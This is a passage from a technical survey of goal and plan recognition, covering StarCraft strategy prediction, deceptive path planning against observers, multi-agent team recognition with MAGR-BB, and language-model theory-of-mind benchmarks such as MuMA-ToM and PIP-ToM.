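In its games against human players, Xelnaga always chose Dark Templar and could not hide the building that revealed this. Most of the players saw it and switched to Observer, which counters Dark Templar. The random forest never predicted the players' strategies better than a program that always guessed Observer, even without fog. With only 49 of these games, small differences mean little, but a player's early buildings are clearly a poor guide to a strategy the player has not chosen yet.

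### StarCraft recognizers since then

Cho and colleagues covered only one of the six possible pairings of races. Krištofík, Malík and Kasáš later classified the strategies for all six pairings in STARDATA, a much larger collection of replays (*StarCraft strategy classification of a large human versus human game replay dataset*). Their labels would allow a broader test of recognizers.

Records from competitions between programs show that recognizing a plan is not enough to beat it. In *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned*, the program Steamhammer predicted before each of 100 games that its opponent SAIDA would use a plan based on factories. The plan it recognized during play matched the prediction 91 times, but it won only three games because its counters did not work against such a strong opponent. In *AIIDE 2022 what Steamhammer learned*, predictions of a heavy rush (a large early attack)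 matched 75 percent of the time, but predictions of a fast rush matched only 24 percent of the time. In nearly half of the games where it predicted a fast rush, Steamhammer never recognized any plan. The match figures for both years compare the program's predictions with what it later recognized, which could also be wrong.

More recent programs for the sequel, StarCraft II, make this inference as part of playing the game. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) prompts a language model to infer the enemy's strategy from available information. In one example, the model lists the enemy's ground units and recommends preparing for a ground attack. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) still describes most of the opponent's state as hidden, so a program has to infer it from limited information.

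*RTSGameBench* (2026) tests opponent modelling in another strategy game with fog of war. A model must find and destroy a target inside a fortified base within 10 minutes, and harder levels double or triple the base's strength. The model is scored only on whether it wins, so a loss could mean that it misjudged the defences or that it understood them but attacked badly. The win rate therefore cannot show whether these models would improve on the 67 percent that Cho and colleagues reached with fog at 500 seconds.

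### Routes that hide a destination

Hiding a building withholds evidence, but a deceptive opponent also creates misleading evidence. Masters and Sardina formalized this kind of deception for movement in their 2017 work on deceptive path-planning. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) explains that the agent aims to keep an observer from recognizing its destination early. It can do this by dissimulation, which hides the real goal among several plausible ones, or by simulation, which makes a false goal look like the real one.

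Masters and Sardina assume an observer that expects the agent to behave efficiently. The observer compares the remaining distance to each goal with the distance from the start to that goal, and favours the goal the agent has approached most. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarizes their definitions. A step is deceptive if the observer then considers some false goal at least as likely as the real one. Every path has a last deceptive point, even if it is only the starting point.

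Suppose an agent starts at (4, 0) on an open grid and moves one cell at a time. Its real goal, R, is at (0, 6) and a false goal, F, is at (8, 6). Both are 10 steps from the start, and they are 8 steps apart. Three routes to R have very different effects:

| Route to R | Length | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Left 4, then up 6 | 10 | R leads from the first step |
| Up 6, then left 4 | 10 | R and F tie for six steps, then R leads |
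| Right 4, up 6, then left 8 | 18 | F leads until the agent is on its way back, 4 steps from R |

The second route hides the goal for more than half of the trip without any detour, so an observer can't detect this kind of deception by looking for wasted steps.

The agent cannot keep up the deception all the way to R. If d is the shortest distance between two points and S is the start, the agent can no longer make F look as likely as R once it is closer to R than

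[d(R,F) + d(S,R) − d(S,F)] / 2

In this example, the distance is (8 + 10 − 10)/2, or 4 steps. Any point closer to R than that is also too far from F for the observer to favour F. With several false goals, the one that gives the smallest distance lets the agent deceive the observer for longest. Inside that distance, the agent should go directly to its real goal.

Masters and Sardina measure a path's deceptiveness in three ways. Density depends on how few of its steps are truthful, extent is the distance left after the last deceptive point, and magnitude is the strength of the deception at each step. The second and third routes both have four truthful steps, and both reach their last deceptive point four steps from R. The eight extra steps in the third route therefore increase only magnitude, because the observer now believes that F is the goal instead of being undecided.

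### What deception does to a recognizer

The agent on the third route reaches F in 10 steps, by a shortest path. Continuing to R would bring the whole trip to 18 steps. By Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1, the observed walk is about 1,500 times as likely if the goal is F as if it is R. MAPRAP would do worse, because it would have ruled out R at the agent's first step to the right and could never restore it.

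An observer that suspects deception could lower β so that it expects more wasteful behaviour. With β = 0.1, the walk to F would be only 1.6 times as likely under F as under R. But the observer would also learn less from honest agents. On the second route, the first step left raises the posterior of R to 0.81 with β = 1 but only to 0.53 with β = 0.1. While the agent is walking straight up, no value of β lets the observer distinguish the two goals.

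Some deceptive planners measure their success by the observer's uncertainty. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) uses entropy:

−Σ P(g | O) · log₂ P(g | O)

The sum is over the candidate goals. Two equally likely goals give an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. Entropy measures how well the agent hides its goal, not how wrong the observer is, so it is close to zero whether the observer is nearly certain of F or of R.

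An observer therefore also cannot tell from its own confidence whether it is being deceived. It needs evidence about how this opponent behaves, such as where its earlier trips ended. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies a neural recognizer that keeps learning over repeated encounters with a deceptive agent. Learning from past trips would help more against an opponent that keeps using the same trick than against one that also adapts.

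An observer may also use what it infers to intervene. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) studies this case and measures deception by how useful the observer's beliefs are to the observer. If a guard would lock the same gate whatever the intruder's destination, the guard gains nothing from identifying the destination, so the intruder gains nothing by hiding it. But a detour can be worth the extra distance if it misleads the guard into locking the wrong gate.

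Deception is harder when the agent has teammates who need to understand its plans. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) is about an agent that has to hide its goal from adversaries while showing it to friends. This is possible when the two groups observe different things, so that the same actions can look ambiguous to adversaries and clear to friends. An adversary would then have less evidence about the team's goal than the team's own members do.

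### Spending effort to see more

An observer with missing or misleading evidence can look for better evidence, but looking takes time it could spend on other things. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) combine goal recognition with the observer's own work in a single planning problem. They solve it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the other agent's goal is hidden, and so is that agent's position when the observer is not watching.

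In one test, an agent walks to one of 21 doors in a corridor and waits there until the observer opens it remotely. The observer earns 10 points for each step it spends working and 100 for opening the right door when the agent is there, and loses 100 for a wrong attempt. It also loses 2 points each time it looks at the agent, and it can't work in the same step, so each look leaves it 12 points worse off than working would.

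In the other test, an agent visits four task stations in a room and needs help at the last one. The observer's own workplace is out of sight of the stations, so it has to leave its work to find out where the agent is. Amato and Baisero ran 1,000 simulations of each test and compared the program with three alternatives:

| Observer | Average points, corridor | Average points, room |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the agent at all times, at no cost | 223.1 | 104.6 |
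| Chooses when to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only recognizes the goal and helps | 68.1 | 53.3 |

An observer that chose when to look earned 92 percent as much in the corridor as one with free, constant observation, and 98 percent as much in the room. In the corridor, it worked for the first few steps, since an early look reveals little about which door the agent will choose. It then checked from time to time and opened the door once it found the agent waiting. In the room, it went to help at steps 13 to 16, compared with steps 12 to 14 with free observation.

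These results depend on an agent that wants help and waits for it. Looking late sets the observer back a few steps, but the observer never loses the agent. The agent also does not change its route when it is watched. The solver Amato and Baisero used could not handle versions with more than about 6,000 states, so larger problems would need a different one.

### Searching for a target that is trying to escape

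Mistakes matter much more when the target is evasive, because an observer that looks in the wrong place may never see it again. *Intent-informed UAV tracking for evasive targets in urban environments* (Ban, 2026) describes a system for a drone following such a target through a city. The system represents the target's intention as a set of regions it might be heading for, and uses Bayesian inference to update their probabilities from the target's observed movements. It then samples possible future routes for the inferred intention and plans a flight that maximizes the total probability of detecting the target over time.

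Planning for detection can send the drone away from the most common route to the target's most likely destination. Suppose the drone has lost sight of a target that has a 70 percent chance of heading for a station and a 30 percent chance of heading for a bridge, so 70 of 100 sampled routes lead to the station. One junction lies on 50 of the station routes and none of the bridge routes. Another lies on 35 station routes and 25 bridge routes. If the drone can reach only one junction in time, it should choose the second, where it has a 60 percent chance of finding the target instead of 50.

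Ban found in simulations that inferring the target's intention significantly improved both the search and the tracking. *Long-Term Tracking of Evasive Urban Target Based on Intention Inference* addresses the same problem by combining intention inference with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error how to follow the target. A target that evades the drone by dodging behind buildings may still be taking a fairly direct route to its destination, but one that knows how the drone makes its inferences could deceive it by choosing a route that keeps several regions equally likely. The sampled routes would then spread across the city, and no single flight would cover many of them.

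## Scoring hidden teams with a learned policy

Planner-based observers such as MAPRAP need a hand-written action model and run a planner many times while the agents are still acting. An observer can do most of this work in advance by learning how agents tend to behave when they pursue each goal. Thomas and colleagues applied this idea to hidden teams in 2026 with MAGR-BB (Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Branch-and-Bound). Its single-agent forerunner is GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning), which Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) introduced in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*.

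### One table of values for each goal

Like Dann and colleagues' program, GRAQL learns a separate Q-function (an estimate of future reward) for each candidate goal. It stores each Q-function as a table with an entry for every action in every state, and learns the entries by trial and error. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and nothing else earns any. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so actions that lead to the goal sooner have higher values.

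Suppose an agent in a corridor is three steps from a door at each end and takes a step to the right. If its goal is the right-hand door, it has two steps to go, so the action has a value of 100 × 0.9², or 81. If its goal is the left-hand door, it has four steps to go, so the value is 100 × 0.9⁴, or about 66. After another step to the right, the values add up to 171 for the right-hand door and about 125 for the left. GRAQL's simplest measure, MaxUtil, chooses the goal with the highest total.

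Two other measures convert the values into probabilities by dividing each action's value by the total for all actions in that state. KL-divergence measures how far these probabilities are from a policy that always takes the observed action. Divergence Point finds the first observed action with a probability of 10 percent or less, and selects the goal for which this happens latest. In the corridor, a step to the right has a probability of 55 percent if the agent wants the right-hand door and 45 percent if it wants the left. Both are well above 10 percent, so Divergence Point cannot separate the two doors.

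All three measures can handle missing observations without filling the gaps, because they score each observed action in the state where it happened. Amado and colleagues tested them on 30 problems in block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid, with four similar goals in each problem. When the observer saw only a tenth of the trace, about one action, KL-divergence had a precision of 80 to 90 percent, depending on the domain. Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method had a precision of 25 to 42 percent. It almost always kept the true goal but usually kept false ones too.

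GRAQL had an advantage in this comparison because it used the state as well as the action at each observed step, and a single state can show a half-built tower. The planner-based method used only the actions. When MaxUtil was also limited to the actions, it still did well with blocks and the Tower of Hanoi, but its precision on the grid was 23 percent, no better than choosing one of the four goals at random.

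The best measure also depended on how noisy the trace was. The researchers added two wasteful actions to each trace, plus two more to undo them. With half of this longer trace visible, KL-divergence's precision in block stacking fell to 33 percent, while MaxUtil's was 95 percent. On the grid, both had a precision of 50 percent, and the planner-based method reached 64 percent. Each of these figures comes from only ten problems.

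GRAQL trained on each goal for just 500 episodes, whether or not its values had converged. The resulting policies were sometimes poor at reaching the goals, but they were good enough to tell the goals apart.

### One network for every team and goal

Keeping a separate table for each possible team and goal becomes impractical. In Thomas and colleagues' test, four agents form two hidden pairs, and each pair builds a tower in its own workspace with seven blocks. There are six possible pairs, two workspaces and 1,092 possible towers of two to four blocks, so an observer would need up to 13,104 tables. MAGR-BB instead trains one neural network that takes the candidate team and goal as part of its input. The same network can then predict what agents 1 and 2 would do to build one tower and what agents 1 and 3 would do to build another.

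The network is a small Transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. For each agent, it assigns a probability to each of 99 actions: doing nothing, or picking up, putting down, stacking or unstacking particular blocks. It was trained by reinforcement learning on progressively harder towers. During training, teammates chose their actions one after another, so each could take account of what the other had just chosen. With the trained network, both teams finished their towers in 98.4 percent of episodes. This success rate matters because if the network gave the true team's actions a very low probability, the true hypothesis would score as badly as the false ones.

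MAGR-BB scores a hypothesis by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the observed actions:

S = Σ Σ log P(team's actions at step t | state, team, goal)

The sums cover every team in the hypothesis and every step so far. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and a score closer to zero is better. (The full score also has a penalty for goals that are inconsistent with the end of the trace.)

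The program treats any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, so a single unexplained action lowers a score by at most about 23. A hypothesis can therefore recover in MAGR-BB, whereas MAPRAP permanently drops it after one wasted action. A random action also tends to be unlikely under every goal, so it lowers all the scores and may leave the ranking unchanged.

The score can be calculated separately for each team because the prediction for a team depends only on its members, its goal and the visible state. Agents 1 and 2 therefore get the same score for a given tower whatever agents 3 and 4 are trying to build. MAGR-BB can score any of the 7,154,784 complete hypotheses by adding the scores of its two teams, so it needs only 13,104 single-team scores. Argenta and Doyle made a similar assumption in MAPRAP, which plans for each team separately.

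### Skipping partitions without changing the ranking

Suppose the observer is considering two partitions of four agents, and each team has two possible goals, A and B. This gives eight hypotheses, four for each partition. The table shows the scores after two steps:

| Partition | Team | A, after step 1 | B, after step 1 | A, after step 2 | B, after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Agents 1 and 2 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −10 |
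| P | Agents 3 and 4 | −5 | −2 | −9 | −3 |
| Q | Agents 1 and 3 | −6 | −5 | Not updated | Not updated |
| Q | Agents 2 and 4 | −4 | −7 | Not updated | Not updated |

After step 1, the best hypothesis in P is that agents 1 and 2 are pursuing A and agents 3 and 4 are pursuing B, with a score of −3. The best hypothesis in Q scores −9. After step 2, the observer updates P first and finds that the best score in P is now −5.

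The observer does not need to update Q, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and so a new observation cannot raise a score. Nothing in Q can score above −9, so the best hypothesis in P is at least e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as any in Q. The observer can skip four calculations and still be certain which hypothesis ranks first. If P's best score had fallen to −10, the observer would have had to update Q before choosing. P-MAPRAP uses out-of-date scores in the same way.

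An observer that wants more hypotheses can skip fewer partitions. The second-best hypothesis in P scores −11, so an observer that wanted the top two would have to update Q, which might contain one that scores −9. MAGR-BB keeps the top ten and skips a partition only when the partition's upper bound is below the tenth-best score. Its final list matches that of an exhaustive search, except that it may include different hypotheses from among those tied for last place.

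Banerjee and colleagues also used branch and bound to speed up Algorithm X, but their estimate could count the same plan several times. MAGR-BB's bounds can be much tighter because each team contributes only once. The problem is still hard because recognizing team plans is NP-complete and the number of partitions grows quickly. The test had only six partitions, but splitting eight agents into four labelled pairs would give 2,520.

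### Perfect final answers in twenty runs

Thomas and colleagues replayed five trajectories at each of four noise levels. The noise level is the chance that, at a given step, every agent takes a random action from those available to it. Because the observer saw these actions correctly, the test covered wasteful behaviour but not faulty sensors. The table shows the average number of steps before the top-ranked hypothesis had the right teams and the right goals:

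| Noise level | Steps in the trace | Steps until teams were right | Steps until goals were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.20 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

The final answer was correct in all 20 runs, but that is a small sample. A recognizer that was right 86 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect result in 20 independent runs. The lowest noise level was a weak test, because fewer than two of the 35 steps would be random on average. Thomas and colleagues describe the results as evidence about this domain, not as a broad benchmark.

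At the last step, MAGR-BB built ten complete hypotheses, while exhaustive search built all 7,154,784. This reduction is less impressive than it looks, because when scores add up by team, the best hypothesis in a partition combines the best goal for each team. Even a simple program could find it by reading two lists of 1,092 scores, without building more than a million combinations for each partition.

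Running time is a better measure of what the bounds saved. MAGR-BB was 2.91 times faster than exhaustive search at the three lower noise levels and 2.43 times faster at the highest. Most of the gain came from updating fewer team scores, about half as many at the lower noise levels and 39 percent fewer at the highest, where the leading hypotheses took longer to separate from the rest. A version that skipped partitions only after updating all their scores saved much less.

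The traces also appear to be runs of the trained policy, which would make them unusually easy for the same policy to recognize. A real team might build its tower in a different but equally good order, and the network could assign that order a low probability. Abdelwahed and colleagues found a related weakness in a landmark recognizer when they gave it five different plans for each goal. With half of the actions visible, its precision was 91 percent by the most lenient count, but only 54 percent when all five versions had to be right. Random actions do not test for this, because they change individual steps without giving the team a different overall plan.

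### Why the teams are clear before the goals

The observer recognized the pairs early, after 1.6 steps, but separate workspaces make this part of the task easy. If the observer can see which workspace an agent is using, the agent reveals its team as soon as it touches a block. The observer also knew that there were two teams of two. Without that information, there would be 15 ways to divide the four agents into teams, and the score would need a way to compare one large team with several small ones.

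The goals became clear only after 6.4 of 7.0 steps. An observer that wanted to help or stop a team would have had less than one step left on average. Adding noise hardly changed this. At the highest noise level, about 1.2 of 8.4 steps remained.

A better network might not have done much better, because many towers begin in the same way. If a team has put one block on another and left the other five on the table, it may have finished a two-block tower, or it could be planning any of five three-block towers or 20 four-block towers. That leaves 26 possible goals, so two teams at this stage would have 676 possible pairs of goals, too many for a top-ten list. The finished towers are visible by the end, so perfect final accuracy is little evidence of how well the network predicts behaviour.

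Anschel and Keren (2026) argue in *WoRD* that an observer should keep several goals open during such shared beginnings. An observer that commits too early may be right by luck, and a measure based only on its top choice will not reveal this. Their single-agent program learns what complete routes to a goal look like. For each candidate goal, it starts with a rough guess at the agent's whole route and refines that guess until it fits the movements seen so far. It then uses Bayes' rule to give each goal a posterior probability. In tests with simulated robots, pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts, it kept its probabilities spread over several goals when the evidence was ambiguous, while competing methods often settled on one goal or became overconfident.

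Brammanayagam and Muniraj (2026), in *MR-TGN*, found the same gap between teams and goals in simulated air missions. Their program represents aircraft as points in a network and records how each pair's distance, speed and heading change over time. It also learns eight typical roles from the aircraft's movements, without labels identifying decoys or escorts. It groups the aircraft into teams, then assigns each team one of five labels: three kinds of strike, reconnaissance or no mission.

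| Phase of the mission | Teams, full trace | Intent, full trace | Teams, first phase hidden | Intent, first phase hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 96.3% | 78.9% | | |
| Aircraft separate into roles | 96.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Mission carried out | 97.1% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 93.1% |

During the approach, teammates fly together, so their teams are easy to see, but different missions look alike. Even a simpler network that used only data from the current moment assigned 95.0 percent of aircraft to the right teams in this phase. Its accuracy fell once the aircraft took different roles, reaching 82.7 percent in the last phase. Missing the approach therefore removed useful evidence about which aircraft belonged together, but MR-TGN could recover most of that evidence from later movements.

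MR-TGN does not need separate workspaces and can handle a trace that starts late. But it learns to predict one of five fixed labels, so a sixth kind of mission would require new training. MAGR-BB's network predicts actions from a description of the goal, so it can compare 1,092 goals without a separate output for each. Both programs were tested on simulated behaviour similar to their training data.

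Brammanayagam and Muniraj also measure how soon a prediction is right three times in a row. Thomas and colleagues count only the first time the top hypothesis is correct, which could be a lucky guess that the observer abandons at the next step. Their figure of 6.4 steps may therefore understate how long it takes before someone could safely act on the answer.

Other learned recognizers do not try to work out who is on which team. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and Jain (2025), in *Inferring Group Intent as a Cooperative Game*, treat all the targets as one group and combine their movements into a single sequence, like words in a sentence. If several aircraft each fly along part of a rectangle, the program can recognize that they are jointly watching the area inside it. A neural network then infers how the group values different ways of sharing the work. The method suits a group that divides up a task,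 but it would not show that two of the aircraft were working for someone else.

### When teams want the same things

The separate workspaces also guarantee that one team's goal does not affect what another team should do. Suppose instead that two teams share the blocks and the first needs block C. If the second team doesn't need C, the first can start with any of several blocks and might choose C with probability 0.3. If the second team also needs C, the first should hurry to get it, and that probability might be 0.9.

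MAGR-BB stores only one score for each team and goal, but here the right score depends on the other team's goal. The logarithm is −0.11 when both teams want C and −1.20 in the other case. If the program uses −1.20 when both teams want C, it scores the true hypothesis too low. The total is then no longer a safe upper bound, so the observer might skip the true partition.

The network can respond to what has already happened, since it takes the state as input. If the other team has taken C, it can predict that the first team will look for another way to continue. But it can't represent a team acting on what it expects its rivals to do next. To include this, the observer would have to score each team's actions for every pair of goals. With 1,092 goals for each team, that would mean considering all 7,154,784 combinations again at every step.

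An agent's score can also depend on whether the other agents are cooperating. In Shum and colleagues' hunting game, one hypothesis is that hunter A chooses its best response to B and C acting as a team. A move that makes sense for A if B and C are cooperating might be foolish if they are not, so an observer cannot score A once and reuse the result in every partition where A is alone.

In a hidden-role game, for example, separate scores can produce an impossible answer. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that plays The Resistance: Avalon. Three of the five players are loyal and two are spies, and there are 60 ways to assign their roles. Players go on missions together and secretly choose to support or sabotage them, but loyal players must always choose support.

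DeepRole uses strategies it learned by playing against itself to estimate how likely each player's actions would be in each role. It multiplies these estimates to score each possible assignment of roles. Because it scores the players separately, an impossible assignment can still score well, so DeepRole also checks each assignment against the public record and gives the impossible ones a probability of zero. For example, loyal players would support a mission, so if two players go on one and it fails, they cannot both be loyal.

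MAGR-BB could add a similar check and keep its bounds, because removing impossible hypotheses can only lower their scores. The contested block is harder because competition can make an action more likely than the separate score suggests. Thomas and colleagues list shared resources and partial observations among the conditions for future work to test.

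## Asking language models what interacting agents want

MAGR-BB's network can predict a team's next action only because it trained on that block-stacking task. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text about people, so it may be able to estimate, without further training, how someone with a given goal would behave. It can also use conversation as evidence of what people want. Researchers usually test the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend under the name "theory of mind".

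*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind with 225 scenes of two people in a simulated home. Each scene combines a video, about 36 seconds long on average, with text that gives a conversation or a part of the story missing from the video. The test has 900 questions, each with three possible answers.

### Helping, hindering or mistaken

To create a scene, a program gives each person a goal, some beliefs about where things are, and a social goal of helping the other person, hindering them or acting independently. A planner then chooses their actions. A person who wants to hinder the other gives answers that contradict their own beliefs, so an observer can't assume, as Overseer did, that messages are truthful.

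In one scene, Kevin asks Jessica where a magazine is. She says it is in the bedroom cabinet, but he finds nothing there. Jessica may have lied or made an honest mistake, so the question includes the assumption that she knows what is in the cabinet. The answer choices are that she is most likely trying to help Kevin, trying to hinder him, or indifferent to his goal. The correct answer is that she is trying to hinder him.

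Other questions assume a social goal and ask about a belief. For example, if Jessica had been trying to help, she must have thought the magazine was in the cabinet. Others ask what one person thinks the other wants. In one, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to a coffee table. If Sarah is trying to help, she must believe that David wants it on the coffee table, whether or not he does.

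The table shows the original results. Choosing at random would score about 33 percent.

| Observer | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6% | 37.2% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |

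Most of these models, which are now more than two years old, could work out a person's belief when told that the person was helping, but not when told that the person was hindering. Gemini treated any answer to a request for directions as help, even when the question implied that the speaker knew the directions were wrong.

### Predicting behaviour instead of explaining it

LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning), Shi and colleagues' own method, first turns the scene into a written trace. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video, and GPT-4o extracts actions and remarks from the text and merges the two. GPT-4o also fills gaps from context. If Gemini reports only that someone "grabs some object" and the text mentions juice, GPT-4o can infer that the object is juice. This raised the accuracy of the actions from 54.4 to 86.6 percent. LIMP also infers the initial state from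 the actions. For example, if someone takes a carrot from the fridge, the carrot must have been there at the start.

GPT-4o then expands each answer option into a full hypothesis H, which specifies what the person believes about the home, their social goal and what they think the other person wants. For each step t, it estimates how likely the person's action a and remark u would be if H were true. LIMP combines these estimates with Bayes' rule:

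P(H | trace) ∝ P(H) · Π P(aₜ | earlier events, H) · P(uₜ | earlier events, H)

Suppose the model gives Jessica's directions a probability of 0.05 if she is helping, 0.6 if she is hindering and 0.1 if she is indifferent. With equal priors and no other evidence, the posterior probability that she is hindering is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. MAGR-BB scores its hypotheses in nearly the same way.

Shi and colleagues argue that language models are better at predicting what a person with a given motive would say than at inferring the motive from the remark. Their ablations support this. GPT-4o scored only 53.2 percent when it received the true actions and answered directly, so poor vision was not its main problem. LIMP scored 55.3 percent without its probability estimates. But LIMP also needs a capable model to estimate those probabilities. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to apply the concept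 of hindering, it scored 33.0 percent, no better than chance.

A mistake in the trace can also reverse LIMP's conclusion. In one scene, Sarah sends Michael to a bathroom cabinet that has no wine in it. Gemini wrongly reported that he took wine from the cabinet, so LIMP inferred that the wine had been there all along and that Sarah was helping.

### Letting the program choose its own model

LIMP always considers the same three mental variables, whereas *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) chooses variables to suit the question. A language model lists the states, actions and remarks in order, then proposes the smallest probabilistic model that could answer the question from the last time step alone. For each hidden variable, such as a belief or a goal, the language model suggests a few possible values and discards the unlikely ones. It then estimates the probabilities that link the variables,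 and AutoToM combines them into a posterior probability for each answer.

AutoToM decides whether to expand a model M by calculating its utility for the question q:

U(M, q) = −H(q) − α · |M|

Here H(q) is the entropy of the posterior, |M| is the number of hidden variables and α is the penalty for each one. If the utility is too low, the program adds the variable that raises it most. If no variable helps enough, it includes an earlier time step and tries again.

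Suppose two answers have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. Adding the person's belief to the model changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. AutoToM keeps the new variable if α is less than 0.5. But it may stop too early when a simple model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, because the entropy is also low in that case.

On MuMA-ToM, AutoToM scored 81.4 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for LIMP and 63.6 percent for GPT-4o answering directly from the same text. AutoToM also used GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o alone came from how it used the model. It scored 84.0 percent when people chose its variables. On Hi-ToM, which tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, AutoToM scored 72.5 percent and GPT-4o scored 50.0 percent. Across all the benchmarks, using only the last time step left out crucial evidence, while using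 every step took more computation and lowered accuracy.

### Scores in 2026

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent of these results. Its program, PIP-ToM, adds two checks to this kind of inference. It keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did, so that facts known only to the observer don't count as that person's knowledge. It also decides which evidence bears on the question. For instance, a remark about where the magazine is counts as evidence about the speaker's motives, not as proof of the magazine's location.

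| Observer | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 57.0% | 48.3% | 63.6% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 84.3% | 96.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 84.7% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 96.7% | 94.6% |

A newer model answering directly does better than AutoToM did with GPT-4o, and PIP-ToM matches the average person. Its one-point lead means little, because the human score comes from 18 participants and 90 questions. Three people saw each question, and their majority answer was right 98.9 percent of the time. PIP-ToM also worked from text traces, while the people watched the videos.

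Direct scores depend heavily on how researchers present the scenes. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reports 75.7 percent for GPT-5.4 on a text version of MuMA-ToM, 10 points lower than Liao and colleagues' figure for the same model. That gap is about as large as the gain from adding PIP-ToM to GPT-5.4.

Newer models still have trouble with harder questions of this kind. In September 2026, *Beyond Belief Nesting* tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind, such as beliefs about beliefs. Both scored about 59 percent when asked to reason step by step, though the main tests were run with extended thinking off.

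### Keeping track of who knows what

Some of these failures may be errors in keeping track of what happened and who saw or heard it. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* with a program called PDDL-MIND. A language model translates the scene into an initial state and a list of actions, using an action model with only seven kinds of action. An ordinary program then carries out each action whose preconditions hold, skips the others, and records what each person has seen and heard. The language model answers the question from this record.

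On MuMA-ToM, GPT-4o scored 41.8 percent when it reasoned from the original story, 79.6 percent when it was given the structured list of actions, and 88.8 percent when it was also given the checked states. With the same language model, PDDL-MIND therefore did better than LIMP without estimating how likely any action was, though LIMP had to recover its actions from video. Yi and colleagues conclude that tests like this mainly measure whether a model can read events correctly and keep track of their effects.

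Models sometimes draw the wrong inference from a correct record. The researchers examined 40 wrong answers from PDDL-MIND, half from MuMA-ToM and half from a test with one person per scene, and found this error in 27 of them. For example, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The model decided that she was looking for chips, though leaving them suggests that she wanted something else.

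### Standard goal-recognition problems

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* gave four models the same inputs as a planner-based recognizer, including a list of candidate goals and a partial trace of one agent, but no examples to learn from. The study compared them with a landmark recognizer in four domains, with about 14 candidate goals per problem. Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the true goal was among those the recognizer returned as most likely, so returning more goals raises accuracy but lowers precision.

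| Recognizer | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 50% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 54.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 32.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 32.1% |
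| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 23.9% |

Given a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B included the true goal more often than the landmark recognizer did, but it returned almost five goals on average, compared with the recognizer's 1.3. Given the full trace, the two did about equally well. GPT-4o hardly improved when it saw more actions, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on general knowledge about which goals are likely. The landmark recognizer took about three seconds per problem, GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds, and GPT-OSS-20B took about two minutes on the researchers' own hardware.

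The prompt may partly explain why GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, surprisingly beat GPT-5.4. It required the models to write their scores before their explanations. GPT-OSS-20B probably worked through each problem first, since it produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, far more than the answer required. GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200. The study did not test a prompt that asked for reasoning before scores. Long outputs did not guarantee success, since Qwen produced even more tokens and often returned an empty answer.

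The prompt also did not state that actions could be missing from the trace. Qwen sometimes detected that an action's preconditions did not hold, labeled the sequence impossible and stopped. A planner-based recognizer would have inserted the missing actions.

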